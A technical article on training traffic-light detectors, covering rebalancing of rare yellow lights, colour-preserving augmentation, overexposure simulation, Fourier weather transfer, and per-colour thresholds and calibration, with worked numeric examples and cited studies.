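A detector can help choose which unlabelled images to label. In *Learnability-Driven Submodular Optimization for Active Roadside 3D Detection* (2026), the current detector counts the objects of each class in every image, and a program looks for a set of images with a good balance of classes. The program scores each class by the logarithm of its total, so extra examples of a common class soon add little. In a simplified version, adding ten yellow lights to 50 raises the logarithm by 0.18, while adding ten red lights to 1,000 raises it by only 0.01.

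Because the counts come from the detector that needs fixing, they leave out the yellow lights it misses. The order of the signals can help find them. If the detector reports a lamp as green and a few seconds later as red, the frames in between probably show yellow, whatever the detector reported for them. To find very bright red lights, a program can locate the lamps using a map of the junctions and measure their brightness directly.

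### Sampling and weighting a rare colour

Suppose a training set has 10,000 images with one light each: 5,000 green, 4,800 red and 200 yellow (2%).

Class-aware sampling picks a colour at random and then an image that contains it, so each of the three colours makes up a third of the training samples. Because there are 24 times as many red images as yellow ones, each yellow image appears 24 times as often as each red one.

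Repeat factor sampling is gentler. If f is the share of images that contain a class, the program repeats those images r times, where

r = max(1, √(t/f))

and t is a threshold that the developer sets. With t = 1, r is 7.1 for yellow and 1.4 for red and green, which raises yellow's share of the training from 2% to 9%. If an image contains several classes, it usually gets the highest of their factors.

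Class weights multiply the loss and leave the sampling unchanged. The simplest weight is 1/p, where p is the class's share of the lights. It is 50 for yellow and about 2 for red and green. *Detection and Classification of (Pre)Cancerous Cells in Pap Smears* (2026) uses the milder −log(p), which would give 3.9 for yellow and 0.7 for red and green.

*Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (2019) allows for examples that resemble each other. It replaces the number of examples, n, with an effective number

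E = (1 − βⁿ)/(1 − β)

and the weight is then 1/E. If a class has only N clearly different examples, β is 1 − 1/N. With N = 1,000, the 200 yellow lights count as 181 and the 4,800 red ones as 992.

All these methods change how a detector classifies an ambiguous lamp, such as an orange-looking one that is equally typical of red and yellow lights. In this training set, 24 out of 25 such lamps are red. The table shows how probable a detector would consider yellow for such a lamp if it learned the rebalanced data perfectly.

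| Method | Emphasis on a yellow light relative to a red one | Probability of yellow |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 1 | 4% |
| Repeat factor, t = 1 | 4.9 | 17% |
| Weight of −log(p) | 5.3 | 18% |
| Effective number, N = 1,000 | 5.5 | 19% |
| Class-aware sampling, or weight of 1/p | 24 | 50% |

With full balancing, the detector is equally likely to call an ambiguous lamp red or yellow. For every ambiguous yellow lamp it gets right, it misreads 24 ambiguous red ones as yellow. Reading red as yellow is more dangerous than the reverse, so full balancing is only sensible if very few lamps are ambiguous.

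### Focal loss

Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, dealt with a different imbalance. A one-pass detector checks around 100,000 places in an image, nearly all of them background, and the many small losses from easy background can swamp the rest. If p is now the probability that the detector gives to the right answer, the ordinary loss is −log(p). The focal loss is

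−(1 − p)^γ × log(p)

where γ = 2 worked best in their tests. At p = 0.9 the loss is 100 times smaller than the ordinary one, and at p = 0.5 only 4 times.

Suppose the detector gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 for every red and green light in the example, but 0.3 for every yellow one. Yellow lights then account for 32% of the ordinary loss and 99% of the focal loss. If they were as easy as the rest, they would account for 2% of either loss. Focal loss gives more weight to difficult lights, whether or not they are rare. This helps when the detector has a weakness nobody has labelled, such as with bright red lights, but it also gives more weight to lights with wrong labels, which seem difficult as long as the detector classifies them correctly.

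*Video-based Traffic Light Recognition by Rockchip RV1126 for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses focal loss because yellow and unlit signals are rare. In *Robust Traffic Light Detection Using Salience-Sensitive Loss*, Greer, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2023) also multiplied the focal loss by 4 for lights that affect the driver's next decision. Their dataset has 30,566 labelled lights from the San Diego area, 9,051 of them relevant to that decision. With the extra factor, the detector found more of the relevant lights at the same precision. They do not split this result by colour, but a developer could apply the same factor to very bright red lights, which a weight for the whole red class cannot single out.

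### Training for the worst subgroup

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) reduces the loss of whichever subgroup is doing worst. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives the formula as

min over f of max over λ of Σ λ_g × L_g(f)

Here f is the model, L_g is its average loss on subgroup g, and the weights λ_g add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the subgroup with the highest loss. Suppose 2% of red lights are very bright. Detector A has a loss of 0.2 on normal red lights and 1.5 on very bright ones, and detector B has 0.3 and 0.6. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which is lower for A (0.23 against 0.31), while group DRO minimises the worst subgroup's loss, which is lower for B (0.6 against 1.5).

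The little evidence on group DRO in detection is not encouraging. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts, includes a Faster R-CNN that detects wheat heads. The detector scored 47.9% with group DRO and 51.2% with ordinary training, with standard deviations of about 2 points between runs. The test images came from places absent from the training data, whereas group DRO protects only against new mixtures of familiar groups. On online comments, where the groups were familiar, group DRO raised a toxicity classifier's accuracy for the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%. A larger share of bright red lamps on a familiar kind of road resembles the comment task, but a move to a new city is more like the wheat task.

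Group DRO can also neglect very small subgroups. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation* (2023) found that the loss of an underrepresented group of images dropped early in training, so group DRO then gave it little extra weight. Adding 1/√N to each subgroup's loss, where N is its size, improved the results. For the roughly 95 very bright red training lights in the Bosch data, this would add 0.10, compared with 0.02 for the other 4,000 or so red lights. A network could easily memorise 95 lamps, so the correction would probably matter there. Conversely, a subgroup that stays difficult, such as dark lights of unclear colour, could absorb most of the weight without ever improving.

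### What repetition cannot add

*Detecting Traffic Lights by Single Shot Detection* (2018) explains that each DTLD sequence shows one intersection. If only ten sequences contain yellow lights, repeating them seven times adds no new intersections, and the detector may learn the buildings behind the lamps. Similarly, in the effective-number formula, if 154 yellow boxes come from three phases whose frames are practically identical, N is 3 and the boxes count as three examples. Developers should therefore count intersections as well as boxes before they decide how often to repeat a colour.

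Balancing the colours also doesn't change the distribution of brightness within each colour. If every red training light in BSTLD appears twice, very bright ones still make up only about 2% of the red lights. To change that share, the sampling program has to treat very bright red as a separate class, even though the label stays "red".

Generated lights can supply missing combinations of colour and brightness, as Gou and colleagues did at Bosch with bright red and yellow lights. *TL-GAN* (2022) generates traffic lights of a chosen colour, with the lit lamp in the right position, to add examples of rare classes. But a generator also learns from the few real examples, so it may fail to reproduce how the camera changes the appearance of lamps that it has seldom recorded.

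### Whether balancing helps detectors

In *Class Imbalance in Object Detection*, Crasto (2024) tested several methods on YOLOv5s, using about 12,000 everyday photographs with ten classes of object. The baseline already used mosaic, which joins parts of four images into one. The table shows AP50 in percent for the most common class, the four rarest classes and the mean of all ten. Mixup, in the last column, blends two images.

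| Class | Training boxes | Baseline | Class-aware sampling | Repeat factor | Class weights | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 12,982 | 71.6 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 74.1 |
| Cat | 1,096 | 72.8 | 71.5 | 68.0 | 69.0 | 76.3 |
| Dog | 1,009 | 58.4 | 57.4 | 56.7 | 51.3 | 64.1 |
| Truck | 941 | 34.0 | 32.8 | 30.1 | 30.7 | 37.2 |
| Sink | 883 | 41.7 | 38.6 | 40.9 | 39.6 | 45.4 |
| All ten | 32,567 | 43.8 | 43.2 | 42.3 | 41.9 | 47.1 |

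All three balancing methods lowered the scores of all four rare classes, which they were meant to help. Some of the differences are small enough to be chance, but the direction is consistent. Rarity was probably not the main difficulty in these images, since cats scored higher than people despite having a twelfth as many examples. The class weights at first reduced performance sharply, and Crasto had to cut the share of the classification loss to a tenth to recover most of it. Mixup did best, but blending makes lamp colours paler, so it may suit traffic lights less well.

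Ahmed, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Exponentially Weighted Instance-Aware Repeat Factor Sampling for Long-Tailed Object Detection Model Training*, report the opposite. They trained a small YOLOv11 to find fire, smoke, people and lakes in images for emergency monitoring. Without augmentation, repeat factor sampling raised mAP50 by 8%, and their own version raised it by 17%. Their version uses

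r = exp(α × √(t/√(f_i × f_b)))

where f_i is the share of images that contain the class and f_b is its share of all boxes.

The settings they give make it hard to attribute these gains to balancing. They set t to 0.0001, but even lakes, the rarest class, appear in 31% of the training images. The term √(t/f) is then about 0.02, so every repeat factor is 1 and ordinary repeat factor sampling favours no class. With α = 2, their version samples an image with a lake only about 2% more often than one with just people. The gains more likely come from chance differences between training runs or some other change in the training.

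Other detector tests show gains for weak classes, usually with losses on other measures. In *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025), class weights cut the share of natural debris that YOLOv11-m missed from 0.52 to 0.17, but overall precision fell from 0.704 to 0.593. The text describes overall recall as improving, although the reported values fall from 0.630 to 0.594, so the benefit may depend on the confidence threshold.

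*Improved YOLOv5s model for key components detection of power transmission lines* (2025) compares focal loss with augmentation, which makes the training images more varied. Focal loss raised recall for vehicles, a class with few images, from 78.9% to 81.2%, while recall for insulators fell from 100% to 96.2%. Augmentation without focal loss raised vehicle recall far more, to 94.3%.

Wilson and colleagues gave pedestrians with darker skin more weight and trained each version ten times. At a weight of 3, AP at the strict overlap threshold of 0.75 rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker skin and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter skin, so the gap shrank only from 6.3 to 5.1 points. Most of the improvement may have come from favouring large pedestrians, since only people with large bounding boxes had skin-tone labels and the test contained only large pedestrians.

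### When a subgroup needs its own examples

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) suggest why these results conflict. They trained classifiers on coloured handwritten digits, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments. For each pair of subgroups, they kept the amount of training data fixed and varied one subgroup's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

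For some subgroups, accuracy hardly depended on their share of the training data. The chest X-ray classifier was equally accurate for old patients whether or not it had trained on any. By contrast, the skin-lesion classifier was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none from that source. Neither a subgroup's rarity in the original training data nor the classifier's initial accuracy on it reliably predicted how much a larger share would help.

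The distance between the two subgroups inside the network did predict how much a subgroup's accuracy depended on its share of the training data, with larger distances meaning greater dependence. Alloula and colleagues measured this distance in the network's second-to-last layer, comparing subgroups with the same correct answer. They used the total variation distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. They also proved that if only the last layer is retrained and the distance is at most ε, changing the shares can alter a subgroup's accuracy by no more than 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. This limit is loose, because even a distance of 0.17 allows a change of 34 points. The measured correlations are better evidence, and they also held when the whole network was retrained.

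In the digit test, the network had to tell odd numbers from even ones, and the digits were red or green. Colour was irrelevant to the answer, so the network largely ignored it, and the balance of red and green made almost no difference. A traffic-light detector has to tell red from green, so this result does not show that the balance is equally unimportant for signals. If the explanation also holds for detectors, extra green lights in the training data are a poor substitute for red ones.

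The study covers only binary classifiers, none of which had to locate anything, but a face detector in *WIDER-FAIR* shows a similar variety of results. When the researchers left Black people's faces out of the training set, recall for those faces was 0.835, compared with 0.857 when they left out Asian faces and 0.865 when they left out Indian faces. Recall for Asian faces was 0.920 with no Asian faces in training, slightly higher than when they left out Black or Indian faces.

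Before paying for new drives, a developer can measure how far apart the detector's inner layers place very bright red lights and other red lights. If the two groups are far apart, more examples of very bright red lights should help. If they overlap, the money is better spent on a wider range of junctions. A small group inflates the measured distance, so with only 95 very bright lights, the developer should compare the result with the distances for random groups of 95 red lights.

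## Augmenting brightness without erasing colour

A team that cannot record enough very bright red lights can make some by altering its existing images. Most training code does something similar by default, called colour jitter. Each time it loads an image, it changes the colours slightly at random and keeps the labels, so that the network learns to recognise a car at noon and at dusk.

A traffic light's label depends on its colour, unlike a car's. If the program rotates every hue by 120 degrees, a red lamp turns green but keeps the label "red". If this happens often enough, colour no longer predicts the label, and the network learns to rely on other clues, such as the lamp's position in the housing. But if the training images vary too little, the detector performs poorly at unfamiliar brightness levels.

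A large hue change is safe only if the label changes too, as in the colour swap that Lu and colleagues use for testing. They also added images made with each of their 12 changes to the training data, which raised mAP on similarly altered test images by 67.5% on average. That figure pools every colour and every kind of change, so the colour swap's contribution is unknown.

### Which changes preserve a lamp's colour

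Suppose a stored image shows a red lamp at a hue of 6 degrees and a yellow one at 35. A hue shift of more than 14.5 degrees towards yellow brings the red lamp closer to the original yellow than to the original red. Limiting the shift to about 5 degrees in either direction keeps it well below that threshold.

Rotating the hue also imitates white-balance errors poorly, because those errors change yellow much more than red. Multiplying the red channel by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.25, before gamma correction, is more realistic and keeps the hue of the example's yellow lamp between 28 and 45 degrees. *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* (2019) describes a more elaborate method that imitates real cameras' white-balance errors and makes ten variants of a 12-megapixel image in one second on a graphics processor.

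Saturation changes keep the hue, so they are fairly safe. Scattered daylight can halve a lamp's saturation, so a lower limit of 0.3 to 0.5 times the original is realistic. At zero, the lamp is grey and the image no longer shows the colour in its label.

Contrast changes move every channel towards or away from a middle grey. For a red lamp with stored red, green and blue values of 0.90, 0.38 and 0.23, and a grey of 0.3, halving the contrast lowers the saturation from 0.74 to 0.56 and leaves the hue at 13 degrees. Raising the contrast by half clips the red channel and moves the hue to 17 degrees, which is still clearly red.

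Gamma changes raise every channel to the same power. With exponents between 0.8 and 1.25, this lamp's hue stays between 12 and 15 degrees, and the hue of a yellow lamp at 45 degrees stays between 43 and 46. These ranges were calculated for example lamps, so a team should compare them with the hues its own camera records.

Brightness is the most useful property to vary. Modest changes are safe with any method, but at large factors the methods give very different colours.

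### Defaults in current training code

Ultralytics, the company behind several YOLO versions, uses a small hue range by default. PyTorch's *RandomPhotometricDistort*, which follows the original SSD detector, uses a wider one. The range for *HueSaturationValue* in the augmentation library Albumentations is 40 degrees, written as 20 because the library's hue scale wraps around at 180 instead of 360. The last column shows how often a random hue shift would bring the example's red lamp closer to yellow.

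| Training code | Hue | Saturation | Brightness | Red closer to yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics | ±5° | × 0.3 to 1.7 | × 0.6 to 1.4 | never |
| PyTorch | ±18° | × 0.5 to 1.5 | × 0.875 to 1.125 | 10% of shifts |
| Albumentations | ±40° | ±30 out of 255 | ±20 out of 255 | 32% of shifts |

PyTorch's function also shuffles the three colour channels, which is a worse hazard. If it shuffles half the images and all six orders are equally likely, a red lamp turns green in one image in six. One of the orders turns a typical green lamp yellow. Albumentations' *PhotoMetricDistort* also shuffles the channels. NVIDIA's *Source code for accvlab.dali_pipeline_framework.processing_steps.photo_metric_distorter* gives channel swapping its own probability, so a team can set it to zero and keep the other changes.

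Some detectors are trained in PyTorch without this step. In Debian's *presets.py*, a copy of PyTorch's ready-made training settings, the "ssd" option applies the colour distortion, while "lsj" and "multiscale" only resize, crop and flip the images.

Pretrained models may have learned from swapped colours as well. According to Ultralytics' *YOLO26 Training Recipe*, the smallest YOLO26 model was trained with red and blue swapped in about 11% of images, while the larger models had no such swaps. The swaps didn't make any labels wrong, because COCO's traffic light labels don't include colour. A team using the smallest model to detect signal colours should still check whether it separates them as well as a larger one does.

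A software update can also make an old hue setting dangerous. Up to version 8.3.78, Ultralytics multiplied the hue, whereas it now adds to it. Under the old method, a setting of 0.5 kept a red lamp at 6 degrees between 3 and 9, but could move a green lamp at 155 anywhere from 78 to 233. The same setting can now turn any lamp any colour, and the function's usage example uses 0.5. *ultralytics 8.3.83 Revert saturation and value augmentation to relative shift* (Y-T-G, 2025) kept the new hue method but went back to multiplying saturation and brightness because the images looked more natural.

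The easiest safeguard is to look at the altered images. Ultralytics saves the first three batches of every training run as pictures and advises users to check that the colours stay within what their cameras produce. Signal lamps should be enlarged for this check, since a wrong colour on a light 8 pixels wide is easy to overlook in a full street scene.

### A robot study of broad colour changes

Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, measured the effect of large hue changes on a related kind of model, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. They trained three versions of SmolVLA. The first had no augmentation. The second had random hue shifts of up to 180 degrees, saturation multiplied by 0 to 4, brightness multiplied by 0.2 to 3, and small changes in contrast and sharpness. The third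 had the same augmentation but left hue unchanged.

A real robot arm then had to pick up a red or a blue ball, as instructed, in 80 trials for each version. Watanabe and colleagues repeated the test under a coloured spotlight chosen to cause errors.

| Training | Success, ordinary light | Wrong ball, ordinary light | Success, spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 78.8% | 2 of 80 trials | 21.3% |
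| Broad changes, including hue | 48.8% | 37 of 80 trials | 37.5% |
| Broad changes, hue fixed | 95.0% | 0 of 80 trials | 88.8% |

With random hues in training, the robot succeeded 39 times and took the wrong ball 37 times, about what it would achieve by choosing at random. The version with fixed hue never took the wrong ball in ordinary light. The version without augmentation had taken the wrong ball only twice, so most of the fixed-hue version's advantage over it came from fewer failures of other kinds.

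Red and yellow lamps are closer in hue than red and blue balls, so a second test with red and pink objects is more relevant to signals. In ordinary light, the success rate was 65.0% without augmentation, 50.0% with random hues and 82.5% with hue held fixed. With only 40 trials per version, the exact differences are uncertain.

The study also supports varying brightness widely. When Watanabe and colleagues fixed brightness as well as hue, success with the red and blue balls dropped to 67.5% in ordinary light and 60.0% under the spotlight. With narrower ranges for brightness and saturation, success was 82.5% and 45.0%, respectively. None of these versions took the wrong ball in ordinary light.

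Fixing the hue did not help much with a second model, π0.5. Its success rates were 47.5% without augmentation, 40.0% with random hues and 51.3% with fixed hue, and chance could explain these differences. Even without augmentation, 35 of its 42 failures involved the wrong ball. Preserving colour in the training images is evidently not enough if a model already makes little use of colour.

A traffic-light detector would probably be affected less than the robot was, since it can still use the lamp's position when colour is unreliable. But the effect would be hard to see in an overall score, because the detector could do well on large upright signals and fail on distant ones, where the position of the lit lamp is unclear, or on signals mounted sideways.

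### The greyscale check

Watanabe and colleagues discovered the problem by converting the input images to grey and rerunning the models on three sets of simulated tasks, a simple test that any detector team can copy. Success rates for models trained without augmentation fell from 81.2%, 89.4% and 58.4% to 0%, 10.0% and 0%. Models trained with random hues performed about as well on grey images as on colour ones, with 90.5% and 89.8% success on one set. The ordinary scores did not reveal the problem because these tasks seldom required colour.

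For a traffic-light detector, the check has four steps:

1. Measure location recall and colour accuracy for each signal colour on the ordinary test images.
2. Convert the images to grey, copy the grey value into all three channels, and measure again without retraining.
3. Report large and small lights separately, because lamp position is visible only in large ones.
4. Repeat the check for a version of the detector trained without colour jitter.

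Colour accuracy on small lights should drop sharply when the images are grey. On a test set with the same mix of colours as BSTLD, a detector that called every light green would be right 58% of the time, so accuracy should be roughly that when neither colour nor position is visible. If it stays far above 58%, the detector is using other cues, possibly the surroundings. If a detector trained with jitter is equally accurate on grey and colour images, and less accurate on colour images than one trained without jitter, the jitter has probably taught it to ignore hue.

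A high score on grey images of large lights is harder to interpret. The detector may ignore colour, or it may normally use colour and fall back on position when colour is missing. The colour-swap test can distinguish these cases if the signal is kept upright. Grey images also keep some information about colour, since red and green lamps of equal strength convert to different shades of grey.

A large drop in location recall has a different meaning, because most detectors are trained on few grey images and may miss some lights for that reason alone. Ultralytics turns about 1% of training images grey if the Albumentations package is installed, which may reduce this effect.

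### Simulating overexposure

Keeping the hue fixed during augmentation keeps the colour label correct, but it cannot prepare a detector for overexposed lamps, because overexposure changes the hue. Take a red lamp with red, green and blue light values of 0.8, 0.12 and 0.04, which has a hue of 6 degrees. Ultralytics increases the brightness value in HSV, which multiplies all three channels equally until the largest reaches 1. The lamp can therefore get no brighter than 1, 0.15 and 0.05, and its hue stays the same. A camera that collects eight times as much light clips each channel separately and records 1, 0.96 and 0.32, a hue of about 56 degrees.

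A program can imitate the camera in four steps:

1. Undo the gamma correction by raising each stored value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power 2.2.
2. Multiply all three channels by the exposure factor.
3. Replace every value above 1 with 1.
4. Reapply gamma correction by raising each value to the power 1/2.2, and round to 8 bits.

The table shows steps 2 and 3 applied to this lamp and to a yellow one (0.8, 0.48, 0.02) and a green one (0.04, 0.8, 0.48).

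| Exposure | Red lamp's values | Red hue | Yellow hue | Green hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 0.8, 0.12, 0.04 | 6° | 35° | 155° |
| × 2 | 1, 0.24, 0.08 | 10° | 58° | 177° |
| × 4 | 1, 0.48, 0.16 | 23° | 60° | 180° |
| × 8 | 1, 0.96, 0.32 | 56° | 60° | 180° |
| × 16 | 1, 1, 0.64 | 60° | 60° | 180° |
| × 32 | 1, 1, 1 | white | 60° | white |

Some existing code comes close to this recipe. The brightness function in MMCV, a computer-vision library, multiplies the three stored channels by a factor and clips each at 255. If gamma correction is a simple power of 2.2, multiplying stored values by m is the same as multiplying the light by m to the power 2.2, so a factor of 2.57 has the same effect as an exposure eight times as long. PyTorch's default maximum factor of 1.125 matches an exposure only 1.3 times as long, which barely changes the red lamp's hue.

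If the lamp is already clipped in the original image, the recipe works for brightening but not for darkening. Suppose the camera recorded a very bright red lamp as 1, 0.6 and 0.2, a hue of 30 degrees. Brightening it gives the right result, because a full channel would stay full in a longer exposure. Darkening it to a quarter gives 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, which is a dim orange, whereas a real shorter exposure would show red. A program should therefore skip darkening for any light with pixels at the maximum value, or work from raw files in which the lamp is not clipped. With an RCCB sensor, it should also clip the raw channels before calculating green, because clipping afterwards gives different colours.

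To imitate the bright red lights in the Bosch data, which stood in ordinary street scenes, the program can apply a large exposure factor to only the lamp and its glow in a daytime image, fading the factor to 1 at the edges. Brightening the whole image eightfold would turn most of it white, which no working automatic exposure would do. In night images, where the road is dark, the program can scale the whole picture. The exposure factors should reproduce the lamp brightness measured in images from the vehicle's own camera, including a few lamps brighter than any in the training set.

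### Labels for lamps that have lost their colour

The red lamp in the table takes on the hue of a yellow one at an exposure factor of about 8.3, when its green channel reaches its maximum. At a factor of 16, its values are identical to those of the yellow lamp at a factor of 32, and at 25 it turns white.

The original label is still correct, and the detector can learn from it if the lamp's position or the surrounding glow reveals the colour.

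If a signal is only a few pixels wide and has no visible glow, the network can only learn to guess the more common colour. The developer can limit the exposure factor for small lights so that the green channel of a red lamp does not saturate, or train the detector to find these lights without scoring its colour prediction. The second option also suits lamps that were overexposed in the original image.

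### Exchanging the broad appearance of images

Fog and rain are harder to describe with a per-pixel formula. *Fourier Domain Adaptation for Traffic Light Detection in Adverse Weather* transfers their appearance from one image to another. It uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, or strength, and a phase, which determines where its bright and dark bands fall. Long waves carry broad features such as haze, and short ones carry fine detail.

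1. Take a clear image with labels and a random foggy or rainy image, which needs no labels.
2. Apply the Fourier transform to each colour channel of both images.
3. Replace the amplitudes of the clear image's long waves with those of the foggy image. Keep its other amplitudes and all its phases.
4. Reverse the transform, and train on the result with the clear image's labels.

As a formula, the new image is

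F⁻¹[M × A(foggy) + (1 − M) × A(clear), P(clear)]

where A is amplitude, P is phase, F⁻¹ is the reverse transform, and M is 1 for the long waves and 0 for the rest. A setting β determines how many waves count as long. At β = 0.15, the value chosen in the study, the exchange covers 9% of all frequencies and includes waves as short as 6.7 pixels. This is less than the median width of a traffic light in BSTLD, so the exchange can alter the contrast and colour of a small signal as well as the haze around it.

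*Fourier Domain Adaptation for Traffic Light Detection in Adverse Weather* merged LISA with S²TLD, a Chinese dataset, and raised the share of images with yellow lights to 13% by adding altered copies. It left out BSTLD on the grounds that colour errors from 8-bit conversion could disturb the exchange. The table compares training on clear images with training on images that had undergone the exchange. All scores are for images with artificial fog and rain.

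| Detector | Red AP | Yellow AP | Green AP | Red recall | Yellow recall | Green recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m | 0.815 → 0.950 | 0.722 → 0.933 | 0.760 → 0.902 | 0.687 → 0.898 | 0.700 → 0.897 | 0.658 → 0.839 |
| YOLOv6m | 0.877 → 0.934 | 0.729 → 0.914 | 0.819 → 0.895 | 0.793 → 0.890 | 0.758 → 0.865 | 0.719 → 0.813 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.910 → 0.970 | 0.859 → 0.957 | 0.851 → 0.942 | 0.825 → 0.942 | 0.828 → 0.939 | 0.760 → 0.888 |
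| YOLOv10n | 0.821 → 0.952 | 0.755 → 0.918 | 0.745 → 0.910 | 0.724 → 0.893 | 0.698 → 0.847 | 0.651 → 0.809 |

Every colour improved with every detector, and yellow AP rose most. The gap in AP between red and green narrowed in all four detectors. Recall rose for both colours, but at the threshold used, green fell further behind red in three of the detectors, most clearly in YOLOv5m, where the gap grew from 0.029 to 0.059.

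The gains also vary erratically with β. YOLOv6m and YOLOv10n did better at a β of 0.05 than at 0.15, while YOLOv5m and YOLOv8m did worse at 0.05 than with no exchange. This suggests that much of the difference comes from chance in training, and repeated runs would show how much.

The same programs produced the artificial fog and rain for both the exchange and the test images, which makes the test easier. A developer who can add artificial fog to labelled images could also train on those images directly. The study compares the exchange only with clear-weather training, so it does not show that the Fourier step is better than this simpler method.

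### Night images and self-made labels

The Fourier exchange is less suitable for turning day into night. Taking the low frequencies from a night image darkens the whole scene, including the lamp, but in real night images the lamp is often overexposed. To imitate those images, a program would have to darken the surroundings and separately brighten the lamp until its pixel values clip.

Real night images avoid the problem. For *YOLO-LLTS*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 4,062 night images of traffic signs in 17 Chinese cities and tested on four cities kept out of training. Their detector, which improves dark images inside the network, beat the best earlier one by 1.3 percentage points in mAP50. That score averages results for prohibitory, mandatory and warning signs, which in China are mostly red, blue and yellow, so detection of one colour could have worsened despite the overall gain.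 They also warn that simply brightening a dark image adds noise and loses information.

Labelling new images is expensive, so some teams let a detector label them. The Fourier study tried this with half its training images, keeping only labels with a confidence of at least 0.5. The AP gap between red and green rose from 0.028 with human labels to 0.075 for YOLOv8m, and from 0.048 to 0.087 for YOLOv5m. The detectors using machine labels trained for 20 rounds instead of 50, which may explain part of the difference. But a green light that the labelling detector misses also becomes background in the new training data, so the next detector learns to ignore similar lights.

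Test-time adaptation, in which a detector keeps adjusting to unlabelled images while in use, carries the same risk when the detector learns from its own detections. A map of the junctions can reduce this risk. If the map indicates a signal where the detector finds none, the program can leave that area out of the update instead of treating it as background.

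## Setting colour thresholds, release limits and monitoring

After training, the developer decides how confident a detector must be before the vehicle acts on its reports. This threshold can differ by colour. With a lower threshold for red, the detector finds more red lights but also mistakes more tail lamps for them. With a lower threshold for yellow, it reports more red lights as yellow, and these errors can outnumber the real yellow lights.

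### The price of finding more yellow lights

*AnchorReasoning* tested three settings of its hue rule on 5,300 lights. The program already had the outline of each light, so the test covers colour naming but not detection.

The results do not give the number of yellow lights, but we can estimate it. At the loosest setting, a precision of 0.06 means 15.7 false yellows for every real one found. If there are Y yellow lights, the rule finds 0.87Y, misses 0.13Y and wrongly labels 13.6Y other lights as yellow. It misclassified 1,406 lights, or 26.53% of the total, so Y is about 102, or about 100 after allowing for some confusion of red and green. Yellow lights therefore make up about 2% of all lights. The last three columns of the table are calculated from this estimate.

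| Setting | Yellow recall | Yellow precision | Yellow lights found | False yellows | Share of other lights called yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.42 | 0.95 | 42 | 2 | 0.04% |
| Intermediate | 0.69 | 0.41 | 69 | 99 | 1.9% |
| Loose | 0.87 | 0.06 | 87 | about 1,360 | 26% |

At the intermediate setting, the rule labels fewer than 2 in 100 of the other lights yellow, but most of its yellow reports are wrong because other lights far outnumber yellow ones. With equal numbers of each, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.97. Moving from the strict to the intermediate setting adds between three and four false yellows for each extra yellow light found. Moving from intermediate to loose adds about 70.

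How much a false yellow matters depends on what the car does at yellow. The research car in Polley and colleagues' ATLAS study stops at yellow if it can do so safely before the line and otherwise drives through. Misreading red as yellow is therefore harmless at long range but dangerous close up, for example when a lorry has hidden the signal until the last moment. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 32 metres to stop. Misreading a late yellow as red can also be dangerous, because the car may brake hard in front of the driver behind.

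### Making confidence mean the same for every colour

A threshold of 0.8 treats two colours alike only if a confidence of 0.8 means the same for both. A detector is calibrated if about 80% of its reports with a confidence of 0.8 are correct, and the same match holds at other confidence levels.

A detector can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for individual colours. Suppose it makes 1,000 reports with a confidence near 0.8, 600 of them green and 400 red, and 800 are correct. If 90% of the green reports are correct, only 65% of the red ones are, so the confidence is too low for green and too high for red.

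The developer can correct each colour separately, using validation images. A common method adjusts the logarithm of the odds:

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b

Here p is the detector's confidence and p′ is the corrected confidence. With a = 1, b = −0.77 for red lowers a confidence of 0.80 to 0.65, and b = 0.81 for green raises it to 0.90. Yellow may have too few separate phases to fit both a and b, so it is safer to keep a at 1.

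As long as a is positive, this correction keeps the order of reports within each colour, so each colour's AP does not change. It also can't recover a light that the detector never reported. It does let the vehicle fairly compare a red and a green report on the same lamp.

Calibration also depends on the mix of lights. If yellow makes up 2% of the validation lights but 1% of those on the road, a yellow detection with a corrected confidence of 0.50 is right only about 33% of the time. A correction fitted to all red lights together can be badly wrong for very bright ones.

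### Other frames, other lamps and the map

A car sees the same signal many times as it approaches. The ATLAS system combines these views in five steps:

1. Two detectors search two camera streams. A program matches their detections with the lights on a map so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, and accepts only matches closer than 2 metres.
2. For each mapped light, the program keeps the last nine detections.
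3. It weights each detection by its confidence. The weight fades to zero over three seconds, and the program halves it if the arrow or disc contradicts the map.
4. The state with the largest total weight wins. If several lights control the same movement, the one with the most certain state decides for all of them.
5. If the state remains unknown, the car treats the light as red.

Suppose the nine detections are five greens at a confidence of 0.8 and four reds at 0.9. If we ignore the fading, green leads 4.0 to 3.6. Another red at 0.9 replaces the oldest green, and red then leads 4.5 to 3.2. The car took 184 milliseconds on average to recognise a change of state. At 50 km/h, it travels 2.6 metres in that time.

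In 230 minutes of automated driving in Karlsruhe, the safety driver never had to override the system's decisions at signals. Polley and colleagues labelled the first ten minutes frame by frame. Within 120 metres of a signal, the system identified its state correctly 99.33% of the time, and they attribute the remaining errors to the delay. Two brief errors occurred farther away, where a branch and a post partly hid the signal. In both cases a single light controlled the turn, so no second light could correct the error. They do not report accuracy by colour, and ten minutes of driving contain few yellow phases.

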